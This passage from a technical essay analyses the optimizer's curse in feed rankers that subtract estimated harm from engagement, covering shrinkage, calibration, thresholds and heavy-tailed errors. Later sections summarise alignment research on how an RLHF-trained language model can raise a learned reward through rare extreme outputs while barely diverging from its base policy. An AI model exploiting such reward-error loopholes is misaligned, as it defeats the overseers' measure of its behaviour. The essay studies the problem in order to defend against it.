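The formula uses the ρ for all candidates, so an auditor who measures it only among the posts people see can get the wrong value. *Ranking by engagement* warns that a ranker which penalises low quality can create a negative correlation between engagement and quality among the posts people see, even if the available posts have none. This happens because a harmful post needs more engagement than a harmless one to be shown. In the base case with λ = 1, the correlation between engagement and true harm is zero among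 all candidates but about 0.43 among the top 1%.

### Errors that depend on engagement or harm

The formula so far assumes that errors are unrelated to engagement and true harm. Without that assumption, the average error among selected items is

[cov(ε, e) − λ cov(ε, h) − λσ²] i / s

Here cov means covariance, and s has to include the new covariances too. It is easiest to calculate s directly from the logged scores.

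Suppose the harm model tends to underestimate the harm of popular posts, so that its error has a correlation of −0.3 with engagement. In the base case with λ = 1, the underestimate among selected items rises from 1.54 to 1.83. Some of that increase exists before selection, and comparing errors at different levels of engagement would reveal it.

A negative covariance between error and true harm reduces the underestimate. This happens when a model's estimates stay close to the average, too low for the worst items and too high for the harmless ones. If cov(ε, h) equals −σ² and the error is unrelated to engagement, the terms cancel and harm is not underestimated on average among the selected items. A calibrated estimate meets both conditions if it is calibrated at every level of engagement.

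Correlated errors could make selection counterproductive. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that if the goal and the discrepancy between measure and goal are jointly normal, and the goal has the larger variance, selecting for the measure also improves the goal, whatever their correlation. For a ranker, the goal is e − λh and the discrepancy is −λε. In the base case their variances are 1 + λ² and λ², so the goal has the larger variance at any harm weight λ.

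### Choosing one item from N candidates

Systems often fill a slot with the single best of N candidates. Then i in the formula becomes the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. In the base case with λ = 1, the underestimate is that maximum times 1/√3, or about 0.577.

| Candidates N | Expected maximum | Underestimate, base case with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
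| 10 | 1.54 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.45 |
| 300 | 2.88 | 1.66 |

Instagram's late-stage ranker, which scores a few hundred candidates per request, would be near the bottom row for the first post it picks. Going from 3 candidates to 300 multiplies the underestimate by only 3.4. A few dozen candidates already produce most of the effect, so trimming a pool from 300 to 100 would reduce it only slightly.

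*Expected values of normal order statistics* tabulates these maxima for samples of up to 39, but it misprints the entry for three as 0.346. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* has the correct value, 0.846, and a polynomial formula that gives the figures for 100 and 300. The popular shortcut √(2 ln N) is an upper bound and a poor estimate. It gives 3.38 for 300 candidates, and for four it gives 1.67 instead of the correct 1.03.

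If all the candidates have the same engagement and the same true harm, v and τ are zero and s is λσ. The harm weight then cancels out, and the underestimate is the expected maximum times σ. With three candidates, it is 0.85σ, the figure Smith and Winkler found for three equally good options. They described equal options as the worst case in a sense, because even perfect estimates could not tell them apart.

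### Smith and Winkler's corrected table

*Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures for three options whose true values are equally spaced, where each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants had pointed out a simulation error in the 2006 paper. That paper's probabilities of choosing the best option were correct.

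| Distance between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment, 2006 | Expected disappointment, corrected | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 83% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Suppose three posts have equal engagement and their true harms are two error standard deviations apart. The system picks the least harmful post 92% of the time, yet it still underestimates the harm of its pick by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This is four times the original figure, which would have suggested that moderate differences between posts almost remove the problem.

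The normal formula gives a rough check on the correction. Three values drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 are on average 0.85 apart. With an error spread of 1 and no differences in engagement, the formula gives an underestimate of 0.85/√2 = 0.60. The corrected results fit this value well, at 0.63 for a distance of 0.8 and 0.54 for a distance of 1.0, whereas the original results were 0.30 and 0.22.

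The old numbers are still in circulation. Ben-Haim, whose lecture notes date from December 2019, reproduces the uncorrected table.

### Comparing the formula with measured results

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* tested the same mathematics on real selections, though these did not involve a harm penalty. Language models rewrote their own instructions, usually producing four versions at a time, and the researchers scored every version on 600 held-out questions. They then picked the version that scored best on a small subset of those questions and measured its advantage on the rest.

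In the normal model, the fraction of the winner's measured advantage over its competitors that is real equals the variance of the true effects divided by the total variance, the counterpart of τ²/(τ² + σ²). Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 questions, the predicted fraction differed from the observed one by 0.064 on average. With 16 questions, the real fraction ranged from 1% to 51%.

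The predictions used variances from the same data, so this tests the form of the formula more than its ability to forecast. The normal model also predicted better results than occurred on the measurements where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad. Using the actual distribution of effects instead reduced the average difference to 0.034.

### Thresholds

Some systems show any item whose score passes a fixed threshold, without comparing it to others. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) showed that this also produces systematic overvaluation, and described the effect as the most general version of the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse.

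If a post's score with true harm, e − λh, is λσ below the threshold, the system shows it only when the harm estimate is too low by more than σ, which happens 15.9% of the time. The average of a standard normal variable, given that it exceeds 1, is the height of the normal curve at 1 divided by the area under the curve beyond 1, or 0.242 / 0.159 = 1.53. When the system shows this post, its harm estimate is therefore too low by 1.53σ on average.

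This is the single-candidate case from *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, and the same calculation works for posts at other distances from the threshold.

| Score with true harm, relative to the threshold | Chance of being shown | Underestimate of harm when shown |
|---|---|---|
| 2λσ above | 97.7% | 0.06σ |
| λσ above | 84.1% | 0.29σ |
| At the threshold | 50% | 0.80σ |
| λσ below | 15.9% | 1.53σ |
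| 2λσ below | 2.3% | 2.37σ |

Posts well above the threshold are shown almost regardless of errors in their harm estimates, so those estimates are nearly right on average. The overall underestimate therefore depends on how many candidates fall below the threshold. If a pool contains 10 posts at 2λσ above the threshold and 1,000 posts at 2λσ below it, the system will show about 10 of the first group and 23 of the second. The average underestimate across all the posts shown is 1.68σ, even though each post below the threshold had only a small chance of appearing.

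The self-improvement loops accept the best rewrite only if it scores higher than the current instruction, so they combine a threshold with a choice among candidates. For 72 changes accepted in the first round, the average gain was overstated by 9.1 percentage points with 16 selection questions, and the normal model predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, the overstatement was 3.2 points and the prediction was 3.8. With 256, they were 0.1 and 1.3. The model's errors on individual tasks could be larger. On one task with 16 questions, it predicted 7.0 points, but the overstatement was 12.9.

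For a large pool of normally distributed scores, a fixed threshold that admits the top 1% selects the same items as a rule that shows the top 1%, so the base-case figures still apply. The two rules differ when all candidates share an error, because the error changes how many items pass the threshold but not which items are in the top 1%.

Suppose that in the base case with λ = 1, the model adds a shared error of −0.5 to every item's harm estimate on half of all days and +0.5 on the others. A threshold that normally admits 1% of candidates admits 2.1% on days when the shared error is −0.5 and 0.45% on days when it is +0.5. The shared error averages zero over all days but −0.32 over the items shown, because most of them appear on days when it is negative.

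## Deciding whether the error changes the ranking or only the forecast

In some systems, the optimizer's curse distorts only the forecast. If every item the ranker picks is already the best one available, correcting the harm estimates makes the dashboard more accurate but doesn't change the feed. The error also affects the ranking when some items' harm estimates are noisier than others', or when engagement carries information about harm. The size of the estimate also matters wherever a rule limits the amount of harm.

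### Forecast error and regret

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study companies that test several versions of a product and launch the one with the best test result. They separate the error in the winner's forecast from regret, which is how much better the truly best version would have done than the one launched. Regret depends only on which version the company picks, so it can be zero while the forecast is badly wrong.

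The pairs of posts in the first section show the difference. When both posts had a true harm of 0.5, the system underestimated the harm of its pick by 0.05 on average. Regret was zero, because neither post was better than the other. When the true harms were 0.5 and 0.3, the system picked the worse post one time in four. Each wrong pick added 0.2 units of harm, so the average regret was 0.05.

Berman and colleagues give an identity in which regret equals the forecast's error measured against the chosen option minus its error measured against the truly best option. In the second pair, the chosen post's estimated harm averaged 0.25, which is 0.10 below the true harm of the chosen posts and 0.05 below that of the better post. The difference between these errors is the regret of 0.05.

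In their simulations, uncorrected estimates keep regret lower whenever the versions really differ. But their basic setup gives every version the same variance, and the objection depends on this. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the system has no other information about the items, a correction applies the same rule to every estimate, so the lowest estimate remains the lowest.

Stuart Armstrong gets a similar result from another assumption in *All I know is Goodhart*. He considers an agent that maximises a stand-in for its true objective, where the gap between the two is as likely to be positive as negative. The gap then averages zero for every option, and the agent can do no better than maximise the stand-in. But people who invoke Goodhart's law usually know more than this. A factory that maximises straight pieces of metal when its owner wants nails will end up with few nails, and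 an error in the opposite direction is hard to imagine. An agent that accounts for this asymmetry no longer simply maximises the stand-in.

Armstrong's symmetric case requires the true value to equal the stand-in, on average, for each option the agent might choose. This is a stronger assumption than that the estimate is unbiased. A harm estimate must be calibrated to satisfy it.

### Unbiased and calibrated estimates

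A harm estimate is unbiased if it is right on average across posts with the same true harm, and calibrated if it is right on average across posts with the same estimate. Suppose half of all posts have a true harm of 0.2 and the other half 0.6, and the harm model's estimate is 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low with equal chance. The model is unbiased for both halves but not calibrated, because posts with an estimate of 0 have a true harm of 0.2 and posts with an estimate of 0.8 have a true harm of 0.6.

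| Harm estimate | Share of posts | Average true harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 25% | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 0.6 |

A ranker that ranks low estimates first picks posts from the first row, where the estimate is always 0.2 too low. Replacing each estimate with the average in the last column would calibrate the model but bias it, because an estimate with any error can't be both unbiased and calibrated. Posts with a true harm of 0.2, for example, would receive estimates of 0.2 or 0.4, which average 0.3.

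Smith and Winkler call the issue "proper conditioning", in a passage that a reader quotes below the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. When choosing, the decision maker knows the estimates but not the true values, so the useful average is the average true value for a given estimate.

An estimate that is calibrated on everything the score uses has no optimizer's curse. Let I be all the information behind the ranking, including the engagement predictions and harm estimates of competing items. Let m = E[h | I] be an item's expected true harm given that information, and let C be 1 if the system chooses the item and 0 otherwise. The choice depends only on I, so

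E[C(h − m)] = E[C × E(h − m | I)] = 0

The average true harm of the chosen items therefore equals their average m, however strict the selection. If λ weights harm correctly against engagement, choosing the items with the highest e − λm also makes the best use of the available information.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for product experiments at Meta. If each experiment tests a different change and the company launches the ones that measure well, a Bayesian estimate needs no further adjustment for selection. It does need one if the company tests a single change many times and keeps only the experiments that passed. Similarly, if a ranker rescores a post with fresh noise until the post passes a threshold, the estimate has to include the failed scores as well as the one that passed.

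### Why calibration on average is not enough

The usual calibration check groups items by their harm estimate and compares each group's estimate with its actual harm. Suppose a classifier gives a set of posts a 0.2% chance of a report. Half of them have low predicted engagement and a true report rate of 0.1%, and the other half have high predicted engagement and a true rate of 0.3%. The true rate averages 0.2% across the set, so the classifier passes the check. The ranker then picks mostly from the high-engagement half, and at X's weight of 234, the penalty on each of those posts is 0.234 points too small. An auditor would find this error by checking calibration separately at each level of predicted engagement, and would do the same for any other input that affects the ranking.

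*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* shows how large the failure can get by simulating software that assigns refugees to cities where a model predicts they will find work. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin built artificial data that resembled the real setting, except that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard evaluation method, which relies on a model's own predictions, still reported employment gains of around 60%. Published studies had claimed gains of 22% to 75%.

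They also found 55 recent papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported benefits from data-driven decisions, and 53 of these relied on model predictions for the evaluation. Twenty-five of the 53 justified this by citing the model's accuracy, and seven by citing its calibration. Neither justification works, because accuracy and calibration describe the historical data as a whole, and an optimiser can concentrate its choices in the small part of the data where the model overestimates the benefit.

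### Shrinkage and the best harm weight

Under the normal model, the calibrated estimate has a simple formula. Suppose true harm in a group of comparable items has mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the estimate adds an independent error with standard deviation σ. The slope of true harm on the estimate is their covariance, τ², divided by the estimate's variance, τ² + σ². Expected harm is therefore

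m = μ + k(ĥ − μ), where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

This adjustment, called shrinkage, keeps a fraction k of the estimate's distance from the group mean and discards the rest as probable noise. If σ is much smaller than τ, k is close to 1 and the estimate hardly changes. If σ is much larger, k is close to 0 and the result is close to the group mean.

*SAGE* (2026), which describes a system for improving the prompts given to language models, applies the same formula to its accepted changes. The fitted distribution of true effects had a mean of 1.02% and a standard deviation of 1.88%. The measurement noise had a larger standard deviation, so the formula moved each measured effect more than halfway to the mean.

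Let w be the number of units of engagement that one unit of true harm is really worth. The designer wants to rank by e − wm, and substituting the formula for m gives

e − wm = e − wkĥ − w(1 − k)μ

If every item has the same μ and the same noise, the last term is constant and can't affect the order. Provided engagement doesn't help predict harm, ranking by the shrunk estimate with weight w then gives the same order as ranking by the raw estimate with weight wk, so shrinkage only rescales the harm weight.

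With w = 1 and σ = τ, the best weight on the raw estimate is 0.5. The next table uses the base case from the previous section, in which all three spreads equal 1 and the system shows the top 1% of items. The right-hand column gives engagement minus true harm, which is what the designer cares about.

| Harm weight λ on the raw estimate | Engagement minus true harm, above average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 |
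| 0.25 | 3.14 |
| 0.5 | 3.26 |
| 1 | 3.08 |
| 2 | 2.67 |

Raising λ to make up for a penalty shortfall can make the ranking worse. Going from 1 to 2 lowers the true harm of the selected items by 0.24 but also lowers their engagement by 0.65. At a weight of 2, the system does no better than if it ignored harm altogether, because it gives up so much engagement in response to errors in the harm estimate.

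If a model's harm estimate is exactly half the true harm for every item, doubling the weight λ restores the correct penalty. A team may also raise w itself if it decides that harm matters more than it first thought. Noise alone, however, is a reason to lower the weight on the raw estimate.

In the table, using half or twice the best weight loses 4% to 6% of the benefit, so a rough value of k is good enough for ranking items with equal noise. The error matters more for the forecast. At λ = 0.5, the raw estimates put the harm of the selected items 2.18 below average, when it is really 1.09 below. A dashboard needs the shrunk estimate, which gives 1.09, even though shrinking doesn't change the order.

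### Unequal noise changes the choice

Harm models are more reliable for some posts than for others. A post from a large account in a common language resembles thousands of labelled examples, while one from a new account in a rare language may resemble none. Shrinkage therefore moves the two estimates by different fractions and can reverse their order.

Suppose two posts have equal engagement and come from a group with a mean harm of 2 and τ = 1. Post A's harm estimate is higher but also much more precise.

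| | Raw harm estimate | Error spread σ | Fraction kept, k | Expected true harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 − 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.2 |
| Post B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.7 |

B ranks first on the raw scores, but A ranks first on the shrunk estimates. Under the model's assumptions, A is the less harmful post 69% of the time. Adjusting λ can't fix the raw ranking, because the posts have equal engagement and any positive λ puts B first. B would be the better choice only if its estimate were below −2.

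In a large pool, these ranking errors can substantially increase the harm of the items shown. Suppose half the candidates have σ = 0.5 and half have σ = 2, with the same mean harm, τ = 1 and equal engagement, and the system shows the 1% with the lowest harm estimates. With raw estimates, about 99.9% of the items shown come from the noisy half. Their estimated harm averages 5.4 below the pool mean, but their true harm averages only 1.08 below it. With shrunk estimates, nearly all the items shown come from the precise half, and their true harm averages 2.17 below the mean. In this example, shrinkage doubles the true reduction in harm without new data or a better classifier.

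A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates the same reversal with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on each box gives the number of coins plus the difference between two dice rolls. One box is marked 50 and its dice have a single side, so the label is exact. The other nine have twenty-sided dice and labels from 36 to 60. The box marked 60 looks best, but each of the nine holds 45 coins, five fewer than the box marked 50.

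Someone who saw only the labels could have worked this out. The nine labels have a standard deviation of about 8.5, and the dice alone would produce 8.2, so nearly all the variation is noise. Shrinkage therefore pulls the 60 most of the way back to the nine boxes' average of 48.6, which is below 50.

Most real harm models are more accurate for some items than for others, so the chosen item isn't necessarily the best choice. The ranker systematically favors posts whose harm the model estimates poorly, and some of those picks are mistakes.

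### When engagement is evidence of harm

If harmful items attract more engagement, high predicted engagement is a reason to expect harm. Shrinking an item's harm estimate toward the mean of the whole catalogue ignores that information, so it is better to shrink it toward the average harm of items with similar engagement.

Take the earlier case with ρ = 0.5 and all three spreads equal to 1, and measure every quantity from its average. An item with engagement e has an expected harm of 0.5e before the system looks at its harm estimate. The variance of harm among items with the same engagement is 1 − ρ², or 0.75. The fraction of the estimate's deviation to keep is therefore 0.75/(0.75 + 1) = 3/7, which gives

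m = 0.5e + (3/7)(ĥ − 0.5e) = (2/7)e + (3/7)ĥ

If one unit of harm offsets one unit of engagement, the best score is e − m = (5/7)e − (3/7)ĥ. Dividing by 5/7 gives e − 0.6ĥ, which ranks items in the same order. The best weight on the raw harm estimate therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.6, because each unit of predicted engagement now adds 2/7 of a unit of expected harm and so counts for less in the score.

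Among the top 1%, moving the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 raises engagement minus true harm only from 2.00 to 2.01. The effect on the forecast is much larger. At λ = 0.5, the selected items have exactly average true harm, but their raw harm estimates average 1.33 below that. Shrinking the estimates halfway to the average, without accounting for engagement, still leaves them 0.67 too low. The formula that includes engagement correctly gives average harm.

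In this example, a single weight still reproduces the best ranking because engagement predicts harm equally well for every item. If engagement predicts harm for political posts but not for cooking videos, popular political posts need an extra penalty. The harm model then has to take both engagement and topic as inputs.

### Limits and budgets need the right amount

Rules that compare harm with a fixed number can fail even when the items are ranked perfectly. For example, a filter may remove every post above a harm limit, or a policy may cap the total harm of a day's recommendations.

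Suppose the average candidate causes 5 units of harm and the other values match the base case with λ = 1. The selected items then have an estimated harm of 1.92 units each and a true harm of 3.46. If the system shows 1,000 of them under a harm budget of 3,000 units, it reports 1,920 units of harm but causes 3,460, which exceeds the budget. Training methods that cap a policy's expected cost also depend on the level of a cost estimate.

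A filter has this problem with single posts. In a group with mean harm 2 and σ = τ = 1, a post with a raw estimate of 0.5 passes a limit of 1, although its expected harm is 1.25. Every post with a raw estimate between 0 and 1 also passes despite having an expected harm above 1. If the limit is above the group mean, the filter can instead remove posts whose expected harm is below the limit. With a limit of 3, it removes a post with a raw estimate of 3.5, although its expected harm is 2.75.

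A wrong forecast can also lead people to choose the wrong ranker, because choosing between rankers requires comparing amounts of engagement and harm, not just ordering items. Suppose a team treats one unit of harm as canceling one unit of engagement, and compares harm weights of 0.5 and 2 in the base case. The higher weight lowers engagement by 1.29 and appears to reduce harm by 1.37, so the team adopts it. The true reduction in harm is 0.69, about half the engagement lost.

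Berman and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a company must decide whether a new version improves on the current one enough to justify the cost of switching. They warn that removing the bias from an estimate usually increases its variance, sometimes so much that the company can no longer tell whether switching is worthwhile.

### Whether Bayesian estimates solve the problem

The shrinkage formula is the normal-distribution case of Smith and Winkler's Bayesian adjustment, which starts from a prior distribution for the true values and updates it on the estimates. It removes the curse if the assumed distribution is right.

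In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian estimates overcome regressional Goodhart. Someone who updates correctly never expects to be disappointed, but that expectation comes from the prior. If the prior is wrong, the estimates can be repeatedly too favourable, and updating need not correct them when no hypothesis in the prior is true. Demski instead requires the estimates to be calibrated, so that nobody could improve them by moving them up or down according to their size. He adds that even calibration leaves extremal Goodhart unsolved, because past cases can't be used to calibrate a model on values that rarely appear in them.

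Posts A and B show how little it takes. Each row after the first changes one assumption and keeps the others correct.

| Assumption | Expected harm, post A | Expected harm, post B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1.20 | 1.70 | A |
| Group mean of 0 instead of 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | B |
| Harm spread τ of 3 instead of 1 | 1.03 | 0.96 | B |
| Post B's error spread σ of 0.5 instead of 2 | 1.20 | 0.80 | B |

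A default borrowed from another setting can easily shrink estimates toward the wrong mean. Mudd and colleagues shrink the measured effects of product changes toward zero, which is sensible for changes that may do nothing. For harm, zero means harmless, so the same default lowers both posts' estimates and makes the underestimate worse. The estimated spread of the errors is also likely to be wrong, because retraining a model on different samples usually shows only part of its error.

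The shape of the distribution matters most for extreme estimates, which are the ones a ranker selects. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of zero, the normal formula turns an estimate of 10 into 5. The method of Mudd and colleagues assumes that large true effects are more common than a normal distribution allows, and turns the same estimate into 9.6. If the errors have heavy tails instead, an estimate of 10 is probably a gross mistake, and the best estimate may be close to zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. Long tails make it more likely that optimising the measure works against the goal.

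Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warned in an earlier paper of the same title that Bayesian results are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so under selection. The *AISC team report* (2023), from a project on softer forms of optimisation, gives one reason. Maximising expected value is the best an agent can do if its beliefs are ideal, but the best-looking actions tend to be unlike those the designers have data on, so the agent relies most on its prior where the designers had the least basis for choosing it.

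*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that the proposed Bayesian remedies are often unrealistic and rejects the attempt to express all uncertainty as precise probabilities. That criticism is strongest for decisions that happen once. A platform makes the same kind of decision millions of times, and it can label a few thousand posts to check whether its shrunk estimates match the harm that followed. The platform can therefore test its prior for common harms. When a harm is so rare that a few thousand labeled posts include hardly any cases, the platform has to rely on a prior it can barely check.

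## Checking for rare severe harms and unfamiliar items

The normal formula assumes that harm varies evenly around its average, but for many real harms, most posts cause none and a few cause a great deal. The formula can then predict that selection lowers harm when selection raises it. It can also fail when the ranker picks items unlike those the harm model was trained on, because the spread of errors on familiar items poorly predicts the errors on unfamiliar ones.

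### A detector that misses one severe post in ten

As with report probabilities, a harm estimate that can't go below zero can be far too low only if the item's harm is severe.

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 posts have a true harm of 1,000 each, and the rest have none. Engagement has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but it averages 0 for the harmless posts and 2 for the harmful ones. A detector flags 90 of the harmful posts and no harmless ones. It estimates a harm of 1,111 for each flagged post and zero for every other post. These estimates are unbiased, since they average 0.9 × 1,111 ≈ 1,000 for the harmful posts and zero for the harmless ones.

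The system shows the top 1%, or 1,000 posts, with a harm weight λ of 0.1. Flagged posts lose 111 points and never appear. The 10 missed posts get no penalty, so the system ranks them by engagement alone. Each has a 37% chance of exceeding the cut-off of 2.33, so about 3.7 of them appear. The average true harm is then 3.7 per post shown, compared with 1.0 in the whole pool, but the estimated harm of every post shown is zero.

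The detector still helps a lot, since without it about 37 severe posts would reach the top 1% and the average harm would be 37. But a higher harm weight λ can't remove the posts the detector missed, because their estimated harm is 0 and their penalty is therefore λ × 0. Any weight above about 0.01 produces the same feed.

Stricter selection makes matters worse:

| Share of posts shown | Missed severe posts shown | True harm per post shown | Engagement minus 0.1 × true harm |
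|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6 | 0.76 | 1.68 |
| 1% | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.30 |
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 14 | 2.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.4 | 42 | −0.2 |

In the normal model the last column would keep rising, but here it peaks and then falls. The normal formula also understates the true harm of the top 1%. Given this pool's spreads (τ = 31.6 and σ = 10.5), it predicts a true harm 76 below the pool average of 1.0, which is impossible. Its figure for the underestimate, 8.7, is too high.

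The result depends on how much extra engagement the severe posts attract. The average harm in the top 1% would be 0.10 if they attracted no extra engagement, and 0.9 if they attracted one standard deviation more.

Calibrating the harm estimate using only its own value doesn't help either. It gives every unflagged post the same estimate, their average harm of 0.10, which leaves their order unchanged. But the expected harm of an unflagged post rises from 5.4 at an engagement of 3 to 39 at an engagement of 4, because missed harmful posts make up a larger share of the unflagged posts at higher engagement.

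### What heavy-tailed errors do to selection

A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws have heavy tails, and the normal distribution has light ones.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied how heavy tails affect language models trained on human feedback. Such training maximises a learned reward, which is the true utility plus an error, but penalises the model for moving away from a starting version, the base policy. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the new policy's outputs.

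They prove that if the reward has a heavy tail under the base policy, some policies get as high an average reward as one likes with a divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof takes all outputs with a reward above some level t and raises their total probability to c/t. The average reward rises by roughly c or more, since a fraction c/t of the outputs now score at least t. The divergence is approximately

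(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P(reward > t)]

For c = 1, the divergence is about 0.08 at t = 100 and 0.002 at t = 10,000 if the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, but it stays close to 1 if the chance is e^(−t). With heavy tails, a policy can therefore gain a large reward from rare, extreme outputs while behaving almost exactly like the base policy. If utility has light tails, these policies gain almost no utility. The proof shows that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues say training may well find others.

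Their threshold results use a setup closer to ranking. Suppose a system keeps only items whose measured value is above a threshold, and the error is independent of the true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value of the kept items returns to the pool average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

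El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top items. With normal errors, it falls towards zero very slowly. With power-law errors and a goal between 0 and 1, it turns negative. If selection requires a measure of at least 10, an item with goal g needs an error of at least 10 − g. When power-law errors exceed a threshold, their average excess is proportional to that threshold. If the error's density falls as x^(−3.5), selected items with a goal of 0 have an average measure of 16.7, and those with a goal of 1 have an average of 16.0. The highest measures therefore tend to belong to the worse items.

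If both the goal and the error follow power laws, the measure remains an excellent guide at the top when the goal has the thicker tail, but its correlation with the goal turns negative there when the error does. This can take extreme selection. In one example, it happened only when the system chose about one item in four million. With a bounded goal, it could happen near the top 14% even when the overall correlation was 0.99.

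*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* distinguishes four outcomes as selection on the measure becomes extreme.

| Outcome | Correlation among the top items | Average goal among the top items |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
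| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

In its example of the strong case, the goal is exponentially distributed with an average of 1. The error follows a power law and tends to be largest when the goal is close to zero. If the density of the error falls as x^(−3) from a minimum of 1, selecting items with a measure above 10 leaves an average goal of about 0.01. With a lighter tail, x^(−5), the average is about 0.0001. The lighter tail gives a lower average because the example links large errors more closely to low goals. Tail thickness alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls relative tail thickness the main factor, but adds that the proofs cover only specific families of distributions.

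Even light tails and unbiased errors don't guarantee a good result. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The measure is exact for items more than one standard deviation from the average, and has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. At very high thresholds, nearly every selected item comes from the noisy middle group, so the average true value falls back to the pool average. A harm model that is accurate on clear cases and noisy on borderline ones could produce the same pattern.

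### Where the results carry over to a harm term

A ranker scores each item as e − λĥ, where e is engagement, ĥ is estimated harm and λ is the weight on harm. If the item's actual harm is h, its true value is e − λh, and the error in the score is λ(h − ĥ). The relevant tail is therefore the tail of h − ĥ, the harm that the estimate misses.

If harm estimates can't go below zero, the score can't exceed predicted engagement. Missed harm therefore can't give the score a heavy upper tail, however severe the harm is. The first result of Kwa and colleagues requires a heavy-tailed reward, so it would apply here only if engagement were heavy-tailed. That is plausible, given the Facebook posts that scored a billion when ordinary ones scored a thousand.

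The same mathematics applies to harm. If true harm has a heavy tail, a policy can cause far more harm than the base policy while staying very close to it in KL divergence. Suppose the base policy shows unflagged posts from the example at random, with an average harm of 0.10. Showing the missed severe posts 37 times as often raises the average to 3.7 but gives a KL divergence of only 0.01. Showing only the top 1% of posts, however they are ranked, gives a divergence of 4.6. A limit that permits ordinary ranking is therefore far too loose to cap this harm.

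Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an output's probability more heavily. They prove that limiting this divergence also limits the gain in measured reward for a class of heavy-tailed rewards. In this class, the chance that the reward exceeds t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scale, and the reward of the best of n samples grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ). Going from 10 samples to 1,000 multiplies that bound by 1.7 for normal-like tails (θ = 2) and by 9 for θ = 0.5.

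They also trained a small language model on rewards raised to powers of up to 10, with the sign preserved, to make the tails heavier. The outputs' scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties. The problem arose from training on average reward. A ranker that only sorts items would have made the same choices with either set of rewards, because raising rewards to a power this way doesn't change which output has the highest reward.

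For the ranker in the example, this stronger penalty doesn't help much. The Rényi divergence of order 2 between the base policy and the more harmful one is 0.12, which is twelve times the KL figure but still tiny compared with the 4.6 needed to select the top 1%.

The independence assumption also fails, because an item's harm can be greatly underestimated only if the item is very harmful. The threshold results assume independent errors, so their worst long-run outcome is a selection no better than the pool average. When the system misses harm, the selected items can be much worse than average.

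El-Mhamdi and Hoang discuss the case where the measure has no long upper tail but the goal can be disastrously low. The large errors then come from disasters that the measure missed. They call this discussion speculative because their main theorems assume independence. For a harm term, the link between missed harm and error is exact, since the error in the score is λh when ĥ = 0.

They also prove that without independence, the average goal can fall without limit as selection tightens, even if the errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of the goal. In their construction, worse items have errors with thicker tails. A harm estimate with a floor of zero can't reproduce this exactly, because the missed harm on any given item has a limit. But a bounded version occurs in the example, where 69% of the unflagged posts with an engagement of 6 would be severe in a much larger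 pool with the same proportions.

### Evidence on how heavy the tails are

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to text. In one test, the reward model Starling 7B scored 16,000 responses from the chat model Llama 2 7B, and the scores were approximately normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. Starling's results on random strings of tokens were less clear. An automated search for high-scoring strings did not find rewards large enough to cause the problem. Zhang and colleagues also report that common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so the researchers had to create heavy tails artificially.

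This is reassuring about those reward models, but the same check wouldn't work on a harm term. A heavy-tailed error normally shows up as a heavy tail in the reward, but harm that the estimate misses doesn't affect the score. In the example, the scores of the posts shown look exactly like the top of a normal distribution. An auditor needs to know the true harm of some items to see the problem.

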